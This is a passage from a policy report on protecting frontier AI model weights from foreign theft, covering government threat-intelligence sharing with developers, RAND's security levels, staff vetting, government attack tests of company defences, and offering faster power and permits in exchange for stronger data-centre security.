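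The developers report back, even if they found nothing. If five developers get the warning and only the one that finds signs of an attack replies, officials cannot tell whether the hackers ignored the other four or those four never looked. The lead agency combines the reports, removes the companies' names and sends the findings to the intelligence agencies. Developers that found signs of the attack get further details.

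Government can also give security clearances to some of a developer's staff and show them the secret material. This allows a fuller discussion, including of how far to trust a source. But cleared staff have to read the material in a secured room, which newer AI companies may not have. They also cannot repeat it to uncleared colleagues, who may be the ones who have to change the company's systems. Clearances are normally limited to US citizens, and American developers rely heavily on foreign researchers. According to RAND, Anthropic asked the government in 2025 to speed up clearances for people in the AI industry.

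The two methods work best together, because a few cleared executives can judge how serious a threat is and the engineers can use a tearline to search for signs of it.

### What developers don't already know

RAND sorted threat intelligence into three levels.

| Level | What it covers | Who uses it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Whether foreign states are targeting frontier models, and how the threat may change | Executives | A briefing on new threats to AI systems |
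| Operational | The groups behind a campaign and their methods | Managers and analysts | An October 2024 report by US agencies on Iranian attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Tactical | Signs of a current attack and flaws that need fixing | Security teams | CISA's public catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to use |

One industry expert told RAND that government shares too much tactical information, which companies can often get elsewhere, and too few assessments that could guide executives' decisions. This is one person's view, but a developer may be unable to tell which of RAND's classes of attacker it faces. A credible estimate from an intelligence agency could help a chief executive decide whether to pay for SL4, while a list of suspicious web addresses would be little help with that decision.

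Developers also have information that officials lack, such as records of attempted break-ins and knowledge of how customers misuse their models. RAND suggested that they also share some business plans, such as building a data centre abroad, because these can change who can reach sensitive data.

### Where sharing breaks down

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle, since a tearline (the version of an intelligence report cleared for wider release) may be too vague to use if it fully protects its source. Delay is another, because hackers can abandon a web address as soon as they suspect someone has noticed it. A warning that spends two weeks in review can still help a developer discover an old intrusion, but it may come too late to prevent one.

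Sending more warnings does not necessarily help. Suppose a company gets 500 alerts a week and each takes half an hour to check. Checking them all would keep six analysts busy full-time, and a serious warning could easily get lost. Experts interviewed by RAND said that government information was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that companies were confused by the number of agencies contacting them.

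Many existing programmes are little used. RAND cites a 2019 survey of IT staff at organisations that use threat intelligence, in which only 17 percent named industry sharing groups as their main source and 15 to 18 percent named a government programme. The survey predates most frontier developers' security teams, and a source can be valuable without being the main one. Still, the low figures are a good reason to ask developers what they need before building anything new, as RAND recommended.

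Companies are cautious about reporting back because describing a breach may give customers grounds to sue or a regulator grounds to investigate. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers legal protection for some sharing. RAND suggested that Congress clarify that the law covers AI developers and weaknesses specific to AI. The law was then due to expire in September 2025.

Even with legal protection, a company may not want rivals, investors or officials to know about a breach, and the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI did not become public until 2024. Some proposals would legally require companies to report such incidents. Others try to make voluntary reporting less risky, for example by removing companies' names before anyone else sees the reports.

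Developers could also warn each other. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit set up by leading developers, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. According to RAND, exchanges within a small, trusted group can be faster and more relevant than government programmes, and companies may be more candid. But such a group has no spies or intercepted messages, so it can supplement the intelligence agencies' warnings but not replace them.

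### Who should be the contact in government?

RAND suggested choosing one lead agency to deal with AI developers. One candidate was the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The institute already worked with developers on testing models, but RAND thought the NSA or CISA might be better at handling intelligence.

The NSA and CISA already had programmes that could be adapted. The NSA's AI Security Center, founded in 2023, shares threat intelligence with defence contractors and tests their defences. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative collects voluntary incident reports from a wider range of organisations, removes identifying details and passes on the lessons. It has also run exercises with AI companies and published a guide to sharing information about AI security. The NSA has better information than the collaborative,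 which handles unclassified information and so is limited in what it can tell developers about state hackers.

Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) made a more ambitious proposal in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. They wanted governments to designate an institution to assess the worst that hostile states and other enemies could do with the most advanced AI. Companies lack the threat intelligence to do this themselves, and governments lack the companies' technical staff and computing power, so the institution would work both inside and outside the companies while protecting their intellectual property.

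Zelikow and colleagues insisted that this institution should not regulate the industry, and that it should keep regulators at arm's length while giving them relevant information. This helps because a company is more likely to admit a weakness to someone who can't punish it. The drawback is that a regulator might not learn that a developer had ignored repeated warnings. Both effects would depend largely on which information counted as relevant, which the essay did not specify.

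The institution's main job would be to study how enemies might use AI, including models they had built themselves, so it would not necessarily warn developers about thieves. Zelikow and colleagues said more work was needed to assess the threat of stolen weights, but they expected companies to need the government's help in understanding threats to their data centres, and to want the government to "actively defend" those centres. Active defence goes well beyond sharing information, since it could involve the government in protecting private property from foreign attack.

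They also wanted to involve allied countries in the work, starting with Britain, partly because AI companies' staff and suppliers come from many countries. This could spread warnings more widely, but sharing secrets with more governments also makes leaks more likely.

### Export rules as a defence against spies

In *A Playbook for AI Policy*, Nick Whitaker (2024) of the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, proposed new export regulations for companies developing advanced AI with substantial military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security would write the regulations, which would require cybersecurity at least as strict as SP 800-171, NIST's standard for government contractors.

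Whitaker rejected the stricter rules that govern weapons exports. Those rules require everyone working with a controlled technology to be a "U.S. person", which would exclude many of the foreign researchers that AI companies depend on. They also barely cover hacking, which he thought might be a bigger danger than spies among employees.

His plan also relied on the government knowing who the attackers were. The bureau keeps an "entity list" of organisations subject to export restrictions, and Whitaker wanted it to be aggressive in adding affiliates of hostile governments. The list works as a kind of public threat intelligence, because a company can check a customer against it without a security clearance. But it is better at identifying suspicious buyers than hackers, because hackers don't apply for a licence.

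Whitaker worried mainly about the theft of methods, which he thought could help China more than access to better chips. He cited an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed for a standard image-recognition task every nine months. At that rate, stealing two years of progress would cut the computing needed by a factor of about six (2<sup>24/9</sup>), which is less than the tenfold gain he suggested but still large.

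The weakest part of his plan is its minimum standard, SP 800-171. He wanted to stop state-sponsored hackers from getting developers' secrets easily, but RAND had placed that standard at SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. He allowed for stricter rules without specifying them, and deciding how strict to make them would require good intelligence about state hackers.

### What President Biden ordered in October 2024

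The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made it official policy to protect the AI industry from foreign intelligence services and, "as necessary", to help companies protect themselves. It stated that foreign countries "almost certainly" aimed to obtain American AI advances and use them for their own security goals.

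The memorandum gave the National Security Council's staff and the Director of National Intelligence 90 days to review the government's intelligence priorities and recommend changes that would help agencies identify foreign threats to AI companies and related industries, such as chipmaking. Within 180 days, intelligence officials and other agencies had to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most likely ways foreigners could disrupt or compromise them. The agencies then had to reduce those risks.

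Another order from the Biden administration told the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks, to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to "critical technical artifacts". These are pieces of information that would make it much cheaper for an outsider to recreate or use a model's abilities, including model weights and, in some cases, training data and code. RAND had listed investment among the ways a state could gain leverage over a developer, a threat that an ordinary security team is unlikely to notice.

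The memorandum also told the Pentagon, CISA, the FBI and the NSA to publish unclassified guidance on AI security threats where appropriate. The NSA had published guidance of this kind, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, six months earlier.

Researchers at CNAS commented on the text the next day in the think tank's *Noteworthy* (2024). Janet Egan argued that a rival that stole a model would avoid the cost of training one, which would cancel out the American lead in computing power. She thought data centres probably could not fully fend off sophisticated state attackers "without greater engagement from the national security community". Bill Drexel noted that frontier models take enormous resources to build but are easy to store, move and steal.

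Sam Howell provided some evidence that the threat was growing, though it came from the chip industry. Several major semiconductor companies had reported unprecedented attempts to steal their intellectual property after the United States tightened its export controls, but Howell called these reports anecdotal. If they are accurate, controls that make it harder for China to buy chips may also make American AI models more attractive to steal.

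Vivek Chilukuri wanted a new way for Washington and leading AI companies to share information, because private companies made most of the important decisions about the technology. The memorandum only partly met this request. It aimed to improve what agencies collected and to produce general guidance, but its published text did not set up a channel for sending specific warnings to developers. It made the AI Safety Institute developers' main contact only for testing models. A classified annex on other sensitive matters may have gone further.

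The timing was also bad. The 90-day review was due on 22 January 2025, two days after President Trump took office, and Chilukuri wrote for CNAS that any deadline after the inauguration would depend on the new administration. Later in 2025, RAND still recommended that the government review where threats to AI developers ranked among its intelligence priorities. The Trump administration's AI plan, released that July, proposed giving more priority to intelligence on AI risks, sharing more threat information with developers, and setting up an information-sharing centre for AI.

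### Would critical-infrastructure status help?

Many industries already have an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), where companies exchange warnings and advice. RAND supported creating one for AI only if developers clearly wanted it, since an unused centre would be a waste. A cheaper option was a special group for frontier developers within the existing centre for information technology. RAND also suggested a separate organisation for chipmakers and other suppliers, because attackers can steal a developer's weights through a supplier that was not warned.

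A more formal approach is to designate AI as critical infrastructure, the government's term for systems whose loss would debilitate the country's security, economy or public health. Anthropic made a similar request in 2023, asking for special status for AI developers within the information technology sector. AI still had no sector of its own, according to *The Invisible Backbone*, an August 2026 paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

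ARI called on the president to create one. A designated agency would then coordinate between government and industry and help write security standards. Intelligence agencies would assess threats to AI and share their findings with companies as far as the law allowed. Officials would identify the most important companies and give them priority for help. Companies would have to report serious cyber incidents under an existing law.

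CISA has proposed four criteria for deciding whether an industry deserves its own sector: whether its parts provide a common function, whether disruption would be debilitating, whether existing rules leave important risks unmanaged, and whether coordination would help. ARI argued that AI met all four, because hospitals, banks, the armed forces and many others increasingly depend on a few companies' models. It thought private developers had little reason to protect everyone who relied on those models, though they had good reason to protect themselves.

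This is a better argument for protecting AI services from disruption than for protecting weights from theft. A developer can keep running a model after its weights are copied, so a theft might not cause any of the outages that the legal definition covers. ARI included stolen weights among the threats to the industry, but much of its paper is about poisoned training data, power cuts and severed cables. An agency responsible for the whole sector might reasonably spend most of its time on those.

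In 2024 the government also turned down similar requests to create sectors for space systems and the bioeconomy, which covers industries based on biology. Officials said that space was already part of many other sectors and that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough. ARI replied that AI has unusual weaknesses and that no existing agency has the authority to manage them. But the objection to a space sector could also apply to AI, which is spreading into every other sector.

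A bigger problem is that the existing sectors are not secure against states, as RAND pointed out in 2024. In 2023, several federal agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, was targeting critical infrastructure. ARI itself thinks major adversaries may already be able to disrupt the American power grid.

These failures show that the status does not by itself stop a capable state, though the sectors might have been even less secure without it. Frontier AI developers may also be easier to help than utilities. Many power and water utilities are small and have little money for security, while only a few well-funded companies develop frontier models, so officials could brief all of them regularly. But this advantage comes from the industry's small size and would exist even if AI were not made a new sector. For protecting weights, a lead agency and a good channel for secret warnings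 matter more than the status.

### Distillation and public warnings

Government can also issue public warnings, as it recently did about distillation, which copies a model's abilities without taking its weights. The copier sends a developer's model a very large number of questions, often through the interface that paying customers use, and trains another model on the answers.

Developers often have the best evidence of distillation because they can see which accounts are sending suspicious questions. But a copier can spread its questions across many accounts and several companies, so each company may see too little to recognise the pattern. Government can help by combining the companies' reports and identifying who is behind the accounts. According to ARI, a White House memorandum in April 2026 described "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models and told agencies to work with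 companies on sharing information and countermeasures.

A public warning like the memorandum can reach small developers and cloud companies that have no staff with security clearances, and nobody has to decide who may read it. But it also alerts the copiers, who can change their methods, so government may still have to share the most useful technical details with developers privately.

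## Should government help vet staff and test defences?

Some researchers wanted government to help developers vet staff, which means checking their backgrounds and foreign ties, and test their defences through security red-teaming. Government is better placed than most companies to find out whether a foreign intelligence service already has someone on a developer's staff, and whether the developer's defences would stop an attack. Even a precise warning that the service wants its weights would leave a developer unsure of both.

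### What a company may check

An American employer can confirm an applicant's work history, call references and search public court records, but not intelligence agencies' files. The law also restricts some ordinary checks. Federal law generally forbids employers to reject people because of their national origin. RAND pointed out in its 2025 study of how to govern AI security that most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where employers may not ask about criminal history on an initial job application.

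Another California law applies when an employer pays an outside firm to investigate someone. According to Just Security's mid-2026 article *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the employer must tell the person in writing what the investigation covers, get their written permission, and let them request a copy of the report.

These rules help honest applicants catch mistakes that could cost them a job, but they could also show a spy what an investigator knows. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which counters economic espionage, told a Senate committee that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggested that government could make the assessment and tell the company only whether it recommended giving the person access. Congress could also override the state procedures for a narrow set of sensitive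 AI jobs. Either change would make it harder for someone wrongly turned down to find out why, so it would need to include a way to appeal.

### What RAND expected of developers

RAND did not design SL2 to stop insiders, and in its 2024 study it called them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. It expected developers at SL3 and above to do much more to vet staff and test their defences.

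| Level | Staff | Attack tests |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Security training, with fake phishing messages to find out who needs more | An accredited outside firm tests the system |
| SL3 | Background checks for everyone, and extensive screening every six months for people with sensitive access | An elite outside team gets substantial funding, employee credentials and the system's code |
| SL4 | Closer monitoring of people with direct access to weights, occasional integrity tests, and vetting of investors | The outside team has a record of dealing with foreign intelligence services, and testers try to copy the weights out |
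| SL5 | Protection equivalent to that for top-secret material, and physical protection for executives and key staff | A permanent team searches for unknown software flaws |

The six-monthly screening at SL3 covers anyone who can reach the weights or another sensitive system. RAND would let up to 100 people run their own code on the weights through an interface that restricts how much data comes out, and up to 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network.

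RAND also wanted companies to train staff to report suspicious behaviour by colleagues. It cited a Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking information from their organisations. In almost 40 percent of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour or changes in behaviour before the arrest. The study covered only people who had been caught, so it is a poor guide to how often colleagues notice such signs in people who are not caught.

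For SL4, RAND borrowed from the Personnel Reliability Program, which the Pentagon uses to decide who is dependable enough to work with nuclear weapons. A similar programme for people with direct access to weights would include some monitoring and, if possible, support from counterintelligence agencies. The integrity tests are meant to assess employees' honesty. RAND acknowledged that it was unclear how well these tests predict behaviour, though at least some kinds deter misconduct. Vetting investors is meant to stop outsiders from using a stake in a company to weaken its security.

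RAND did not think the government had to accredit an SL5 system, so a developer could in principle run its own equivalent of the government's checks on staff who handle top-secret material. But a company would probably struggle to match those checks without access to intelligence files.

### What a clearance adds

A security clearance is official permission to see secret information. A federal agency or a company doing classified work has to sponsor the applicant, so most AI researchers cannot get one unless their employer has a suitable government contract.

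The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, investigates most candidates for security clearances. Officials then weigh the findings against published guidelines on matters such as foreign influence and financial vulnerability. After granting a clearance, the government keeps checking criminal, financial and terrorism-related databases for new problems, since people's circumstances change. A check at hiring would probably not have stopped the Google engineer who stole trade secrets, because his secret dealings with Chinese companies took place while he worked there.

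Getting a security clearance often takes months. RAND reported in 2025 that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had a substantial backlog of investigations and warned that adding AI staff could make the delays worse. *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), an Institute for Law & AI paper on bringing outside experts into government during an AI crisis, found clearances too slow for that purpose. Even the government's faster hiring routes routinely took three to six months. AI developers release new models so often that a researcher could miss most of a project while waiting for approval.

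A clearance does not guarantee loyalty either. The spies RAND cited in 2024 included Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, and Ana Montes, a Pentagon analyst who spied for Cuba. Both had clearances and went undetected for many years. RAND added in its 2025 study that government vetting concentrates on threats such as espionage and terrorism, so it may miss employees who are careless or who steal for money.

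Vetting also raises false alarms, because databases can be incomplete or out of date. For illustration, suppose a company has 2,000 employees, two of whom are spies, and its screening catches half of all spies and wrongly flags 2 percent of honest people. It would flag one spy and about 40 honest employees, so almost everyone flagged would be innocent. If the company screened only the 100 people with access to the weights, it would have about two false alarms, few enough to investigate properly.

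### Who wanted government to vet staff?

Few of the proposals from 2023 and 2024 asked government to clear or screen developers' staff. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Lock Down the Labs* did so most bluntly, calling for extreme vetting and security clearances as part of a much wider tightening of security. Jeffrey Ladish favoured a partnership with government but proposed no screening programme. RAND's 2024 study suggested only that counterintelligence agencies help.

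Other researchers proposed rules for companies. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), Gladstone AI's action plan for the State Department, warned that poor security could let someone steal advanced models and use them against the United States. Its executive summary proposed compulsory interim safeguards, followed by a new agency with the power to license AI development. The summary did not mention staff vetting or attack tests, though the agency could have required both. Nick Whitaker of the Manhattan Institute wanted security rules that would not exclude foreign researchers.

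The requests became more specific in 2025. Anthropic asked for faster security clearances, and IFP proposed a wider deal with developers that included clearances and attack tests. RAND's 2025 study described three ways government could help with vetting.

The most thorough option was to give security clearances to employees in sensitive roles even if they were not working on a federal contract, on the grounds that their work was of national interest. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency would investigate them as it does other candidates. Only US citizens would be eligible.

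RAND's second option was a partial investigation without a clearance. DCSA might check whether someone had links to a foreign intelligence service and share the findings with the company, which would decide how much access to give them. The checks could include foreign nationals, but DCSA would need new legal authority and procedures.

The lightest option was for companies to send names to a government agency, which would check them against security databases for ties to foreign intelligence, terrorism or serious crime. The company would learn only whether each person had passed. The government has done similar checks on people who work in ports. It also checked people seeking access to chemical plants against a terrorist watchlist, under a programme that has since expired. According to RAND, that programme identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism.

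The chemical programme is a better guide to how to vet staff than to the likely results. A watchlist can identify people officials already suspect, but a competent intelligence service would presumably recruit someone they do not. A simple pass would therefore mean only that the government had found nothing, and a company might mistake it for proof that the person was trustworthy.

### Vetting without excluding foreign researchers

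A citizenship requirement would hurt American developers. Just Security cites a CSET estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. The share who could not get a clearance is smaller, because many immigrants become citizens and some Americans study abroad. But a developer that lost even a quarter of its best researchers would fall behind, and some of those researchers might join its foreign rivals.

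China is both the main espionage concern and a major source of talent. According to a survey cited by Just Security, 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree there, up from 29 percent five years earlier. Turning all of them away would help China recruit the people it most wants.

A dispute in June 2026 showed how disruptive a rule based on nationality can be. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide, including for its foreign employees. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation, but Just Security noted that the department could still take similar action against future models.

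Just Security recommended matching the depth of vetting to the harm a person could do. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a check of their names against government lists. Those who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would get a closer review, and the few who can move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would get the closest. Defence contractors and chipmakers already use similar plans to decide which foreign employees may see export-controlled technology.

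Focusing on people with access to the weights makes sense because it limits both the number of investigations and the harm from mistakes. But an engineer who cannot read the weights might still let a hacker into the system that protects them, so RAND called for at least a basic background check on everyone from SL3 upwards.

Just Security also wanted vetting to depend on a person's contacts and conduct instead of nationality. It cited an existing weapons export rule based on "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with their citizens. This is fairer than a ban, but it could still single out many people by origin. For example, a researcher born in Beijing who visits her parents every year travels there regularly and has continuing contact with Chinese citizens. Investigators would have to distinguish family life from signs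 of risk, such as an undisclosed job or unexplained payments.

Vetting would not remove every legal barrier. Some tests of AI models could produce information covered by weapons-export rules, and the United States has a policy of refusing licences under those rules for Chinese nationals. According to Just Security, developers might have to exclude Chinese nationals from certain weapons-related tests, but not from work with models generally.

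RAND saw privacy as another objection, since vetting gives both an employer and the government personal information. It wanted clear rules on how they could use and store the information, and consistent criteria for deciding who gets access. Limiting full investigations to a small group would also reduce the privacy problem, because most employees would not have to give the government details of their finances and families.

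### Testing the company as well as the model

In AI policy, "red-teaming" usually means trying to get dangerous or unwanted answers out of a model. The White House's 2023 voluntary commitments used the term this way, and President Biden's executive order that October defined it as structured testing to find flaws in an AI system. A model could do well on all such tests even if its weights were on a badly protected server where a thief could copy them.

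Government testing of models has since grown. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had just agreed to let it test unreleased models, as Anthropic and OpenAI already did. Officials can learn a lot from these agreements about what the models can do, but far less about how well the companies protect them.

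In simulated attacks on the company itself, RAND wanted an outside team, from SL3 upwards, to see the system's design and code and have an employee's login details, so that it could imitate a dishonest insider. RAND also wanted the team to test each layer of defence separately and treat the failure of any one as a failure of the whole. Otherwise a strong outer layer might stop every attack and hide that the layers behind it don't work.

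At SL4, the company also tests the protected system's isolation by placing software inside it that tries to copy itself and contact a computer on the internet. A human team starts from the machine that holds the weights and looks for less obvious ways to get data out. RAND found in 2025 that the main existing security standards had no detailed requirements for either kind of test, so a company could comply with them without trying to steal its own weights.

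### What government attackers could add

Several large developers already test their own security or hire outsiders to do it. According to RAND, government teams have three advantages over commercial ones. They can use secret intelligence to imitate the methods of particular states. They have experience with isolated networks like those that SL5 requires. They can spend longer on a single target. Commercial tests typically last two to three months, whereas CISA once spent eight months testing a civilian agency's defences by imitating a foreign state that wanted lasting access to the agency's network.

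The length of a test matters because a patient intruder can wait for someone to make a mistake. A short test may end before an administrator leaves a password in the wrong place or a new software flaw appears, and a company that passes it may believe it is safer than it is.

Of the proposals from 2023 and 2024, Aschenbrenner's again came closest to a government testing service. He wanted the NSA or a similar agency to attack developers' systems continually. In 2025, RAND suggested extending to frontier developers the free testing that the NSA already provides to defence contractors and CISA to operators of critical infrastructure.

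The government's red teams may not have the capacity for these tests. RAND reported that they struggled to hire and keep staff, that demand for them across the Defense Department was high, and that CISA had lost red-team personnel in early 2025. If five developers each had one eight-month test a year, the work would occupy more than three full teams. Those teams would be unavailable to hospitals, water utilities and others that cannot afford to hire their own.

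Companies may also be reluctant to let government hackers in. They worry about exposing trade secrets and customers' data, disrupting their work, and giving officials a reason to investigate them further. RAND suggested starting with "purple-teaming", in which the attackers work openly alongside the company's defenders and show them each technique. This builds trust and teaches the defenders, but it cannot test whether they would have noticed the attack, because they already know about it.

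State-level tests also involve secrets that the government may want to keep. If the NSA breaks in through a software flaw that only it knows about, it must either reveal the flaw or leave the company unable to fix it. Revealing it would help protect everyone who uses the software, but the agency would lose a way of spying on foreign targets. Officials would have to settle this before the test, or the company could fail and never find out how the agency got in.

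### Who pays, and who sees the results?

Free tests encourage companies to take part, and the public has a reason to pay because it would bear much of the harm from a theft. But free testing would subsidise frontier developers, which are rich enough to pay. It would be fairer to charge them for routine tests and spend public money on what only government can provide, such as imitating a particular foreign intelligence service. The fees could also pay for more testers, so that AI companies did not take testers away from poorer organisations.

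Nuclear power is a stricter precedent. A 2005 law required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to stage mock armed attacks on American nuclear power plants at least once every three years. Plant operators cannot decline and must fix the weaknesses the exercises reveal, and the industry pays for most of the commission's work through fees. The exercises test whether guards can stop intruders from sabotaging a reactor. Thieves would usually steal model weights over a network, so testers of AI companies would have to spend much more time on computers and staff than on fences.

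Thieves could use the results of any such test to break in, which is a good reason to give the full report only to the company and the few officials who need it. RAND suggested that government publish anonymous lessons with the company's consent. It cited a 2023 notice in which the NSA and CISA described ten common mistakes they had found at large organisations. Frontier developers are harder to keep anonymous because there are so few of them that an unusual detail could identify the company.

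Whether officials can use the findings against a company depends on the arrangement. For a voluntary partnership, RAND proposed that government and the company agree in advance on what the test covers and who may see the results. In RAND's compulsory system, government attack tests would help a regulator check compliance, and a company that fell short could face penalties or have to suspend operations.

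The threat of punishment encourages companies to fix weaknesses, but also to steer voluntary testers towards their best-defended systems. One compromise would be to protect a company from penalties for any weakness a voluntary test reveals, provided that it fixes the problem by an agreed date. This would give companies less reason to hide weak systems from testers while still pressing them to fix what the tests find.

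### A sprint toward SL5

The most ambitious plan for combining these services came in 2025 from Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 study. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's essay for IFP, proposed a national programme, coordinated by the White House, to make SL5 available within a few years. The programme would cover software, hardware, staff, buildings, and services such as attack tests and threat intelligence.

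Nevo's aim was "optionality", meaning that government and industry would develop the tools for SL5 now but would not have to use all of them immediately. If a model turned out to be critical to national security, its developer or a government agency could then protect it quickly instead of starting years of work. This avoids much of the conflict between speed and security, because the tools don't slow anyone down until they have to use them. But companies might put off using them until after a theft.

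CISA and DCSA would develop a process for screening people with access to sensitive systems. Nevo wanted it to be thorough without delaying hiring too much, and thought it might need exceptions to employment law, with the rules on nuclear facilities as a precedent. Staff would also have a clear way to tell the government about threats and suspicious approaches. This is a useful addition because an employee whom a foreign intelligence service is blackmailing may need protection more than investigation.

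The attack tests would be much tougher than RAND's purple-teaming. Every three months, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would lead "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems. Testers would use unknown software flaws, break into buildings and deceive employees. Companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly, though Nevo did not specify a penalty for failing to.

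The schedule may be too ambitious. Five developers would need 20 tests a year, and an eight-month campaign like CISA's would not fit into the three months between tests. A mix of frequent short tests and occasional long ones might reveal more. The CIA's role would need legal limits, because a 1947 law bars the agency from internal-security functions. A company can agree to a test, but its employees have not agreed to let government agents deceive or tempt them, so rules would have to limit what testers could do.

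Nevo set out the clearest staged plan for building secure sites. Agencies would first study whether an SL5 data centre was feasible and whether they could convert existing sites. The Defense or Energy Department would then build or fund small pilot sites that could run trained models but not train new ones from scratch. The pilots would test the technology and give staff practice. They could also house a model in an emergency if it proved more dangerous than expected. If the pilots succeeded, full-scale sites would follow. Government would own them and public-private partnerships would run them, much as such partnerships run the Energy Department's national laboratories.

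Nevo estimated that the full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. That figure excludes vetting and attack tests, for which he gave no estimate. Both would probably cost far less than the sites, and both could start before the sites are built. Nevo thought each part of the plan was worth doing even without the rest.

Building secure data centres would also create a vetting problem, because a builder who hides a device in a wall could do as much damage as a researcher with access to the weights. In 2025, Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) noted that private firms, many of them new to defence work, would have to build the secure centres that the Trump administration wanted for military and intelligence use. He called on the Defense Department to vet and monitor everyone involved.

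In June 2026 President Trump adopted part of this agenda. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced American AI. These partnerships may include vetting staff, joint "AI red-team exercises", better security for data centres, and research that companies cannot do alone. Officials also had 90 days to plan how national security agencies would get enough computing power, including from highly secure AI facilities.

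The memorandum is much less demanding than Nevo's sprint. Companies can decline to take part, and officials can choose which kinds of help to offer. The memorandum sets no schedule for tests or deadline for fixing weaknesses. It also leaves open whether the exercises would attack a company's defences or only probe its models.

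## Should government trade energy and permits for stronger security?

Companies can decline the partnerships in President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, so officials need to offer something they want. IFP proposed that government help developers get electricity for very large data centres sooner, on condition that they protect what they build there from foreign states.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) developed this idea over a series of papers. The overview, *Compute in America* (June 2024), set three goals: build AI computing infrastructure in the United States, power it with new energy technologies, and develop security technology faster. In the second piece, published on 23 October 2024, IFP warned that new data centres would be a poor investment if they had the same security gaps as existing ones. It suggested "special compute zones", such as former coal sites, where government would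 speed up permits and share the cost of new power plants. Any data centre in a zone would have to meet minimum security requirements.

That sketch was one paragraph long. IFP published the detailed bargain in early 2025, just after most of the proposals on weight security had appeared.

### Why companies want power quickly

Training GPT-4 reportedly took about 30 megawatts. IFP expected the largest AI clusters, groups of computers that work together on one task, to need more than a hundred times as much by 2030. That is about 5 gigawatts, the output of several large nuclear reactors. But a new American transmission line takes ten years on average, and the largest maker of gas turbines had reportedly sold out beyond 2030.

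Companies care much more about when they get power than what it costs. IFP calculated that building a data centre cost about $45,000 for each Nvidia H100 chip, or $11,250 a year over four years. Electricity for the chip cost about $550 a year. Halving the price of power would save about $275 a year, while leaving the chip idle for a month would waste more than $900.

Faster permits also cost the Treasury little, which makes them easier to offer than cash. But they may burden other people, such as a power plant's neighbours.

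How much companies would give up for electricity depends on how scarce it is, and forecasts varied widely. IFP estimated that AI data centres worldwide would need 130 more gigawatts by 2030, while American generating capacity was due to grow by only 30. Goldman Sachs expected AI to need about 20 more gigawatts, which would leave government with less to bargain with.

### What each side would do

Under the 2025 plan, a White House "czar" would coordinate the agencies and lead a search for sites, including federal land, retiring coal plants and land near existing nuclear plants. Agencies would then speed up environmental reviews and help finance new power plants.

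In return, the companies that built, operated or used the data centres would have to invest in security for their supply chains, staff, hardware and networks, with the aim of stopping the most sophisticated attackers. Government agencies would also test defences, screen staff and help design the sites, and could track and guard equipment shipments to prevent tampering.

IFP wanted companies to start with existing standards, including CMMC Level 3, FedRAMP High, SP 800-171 and the top level of CISA's "zero trust" model, under which each person or program gets only the access a task requires. IFP acknowledged that these standards were not enough to stop the most capable states, and in October 2024 it had set a higher target, SL4, for the next generation of clusters.

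IFP wanted the government to fill the gap by having NIST look for weaknesses in the hardware standards and federal laboratories research confidential computing for whole clusters. This is sensible as a research programme, but IFP did not specify how much a company would have to do beyond the listed standards to keep its permits.

### The legal tools

IFP relied mainly on the Defense Production Act, the law that President Biden had used to make developers report on their security. Title I lets the president require suppliers to fill certain orders first, so officials could move data centres to the front of the queue for turbines and transformers. This would not produce more turbines in the short run, so other buyers would wait longer.

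Title III allows the president to support industries that matter to national defence with loans and purchase agreements, and government could attach security requirements to the money. IFP also thought the title might let officials shorten or waive reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes agencies study the environmental effects of major decisions, such as leasing federal land. Full studies took 4.6 years on average in 2012, according to figures IFP cited from Congress's audit office. The Energy Department typically needed only a day or two for minor projects that qualified for an exemption.

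Much of the delay comes from the threat of lawsuits. In *Compute in America*, a talk about the series, Datta (2025) gave the example of the Cardinal-Hickory transmission line. Its developers entered the public approval process in 2014 and had their first approvals by 2020, but litigation helped delay completion until 2024. Agencies respond to this risk by making their reviews longer and harder to challenge.

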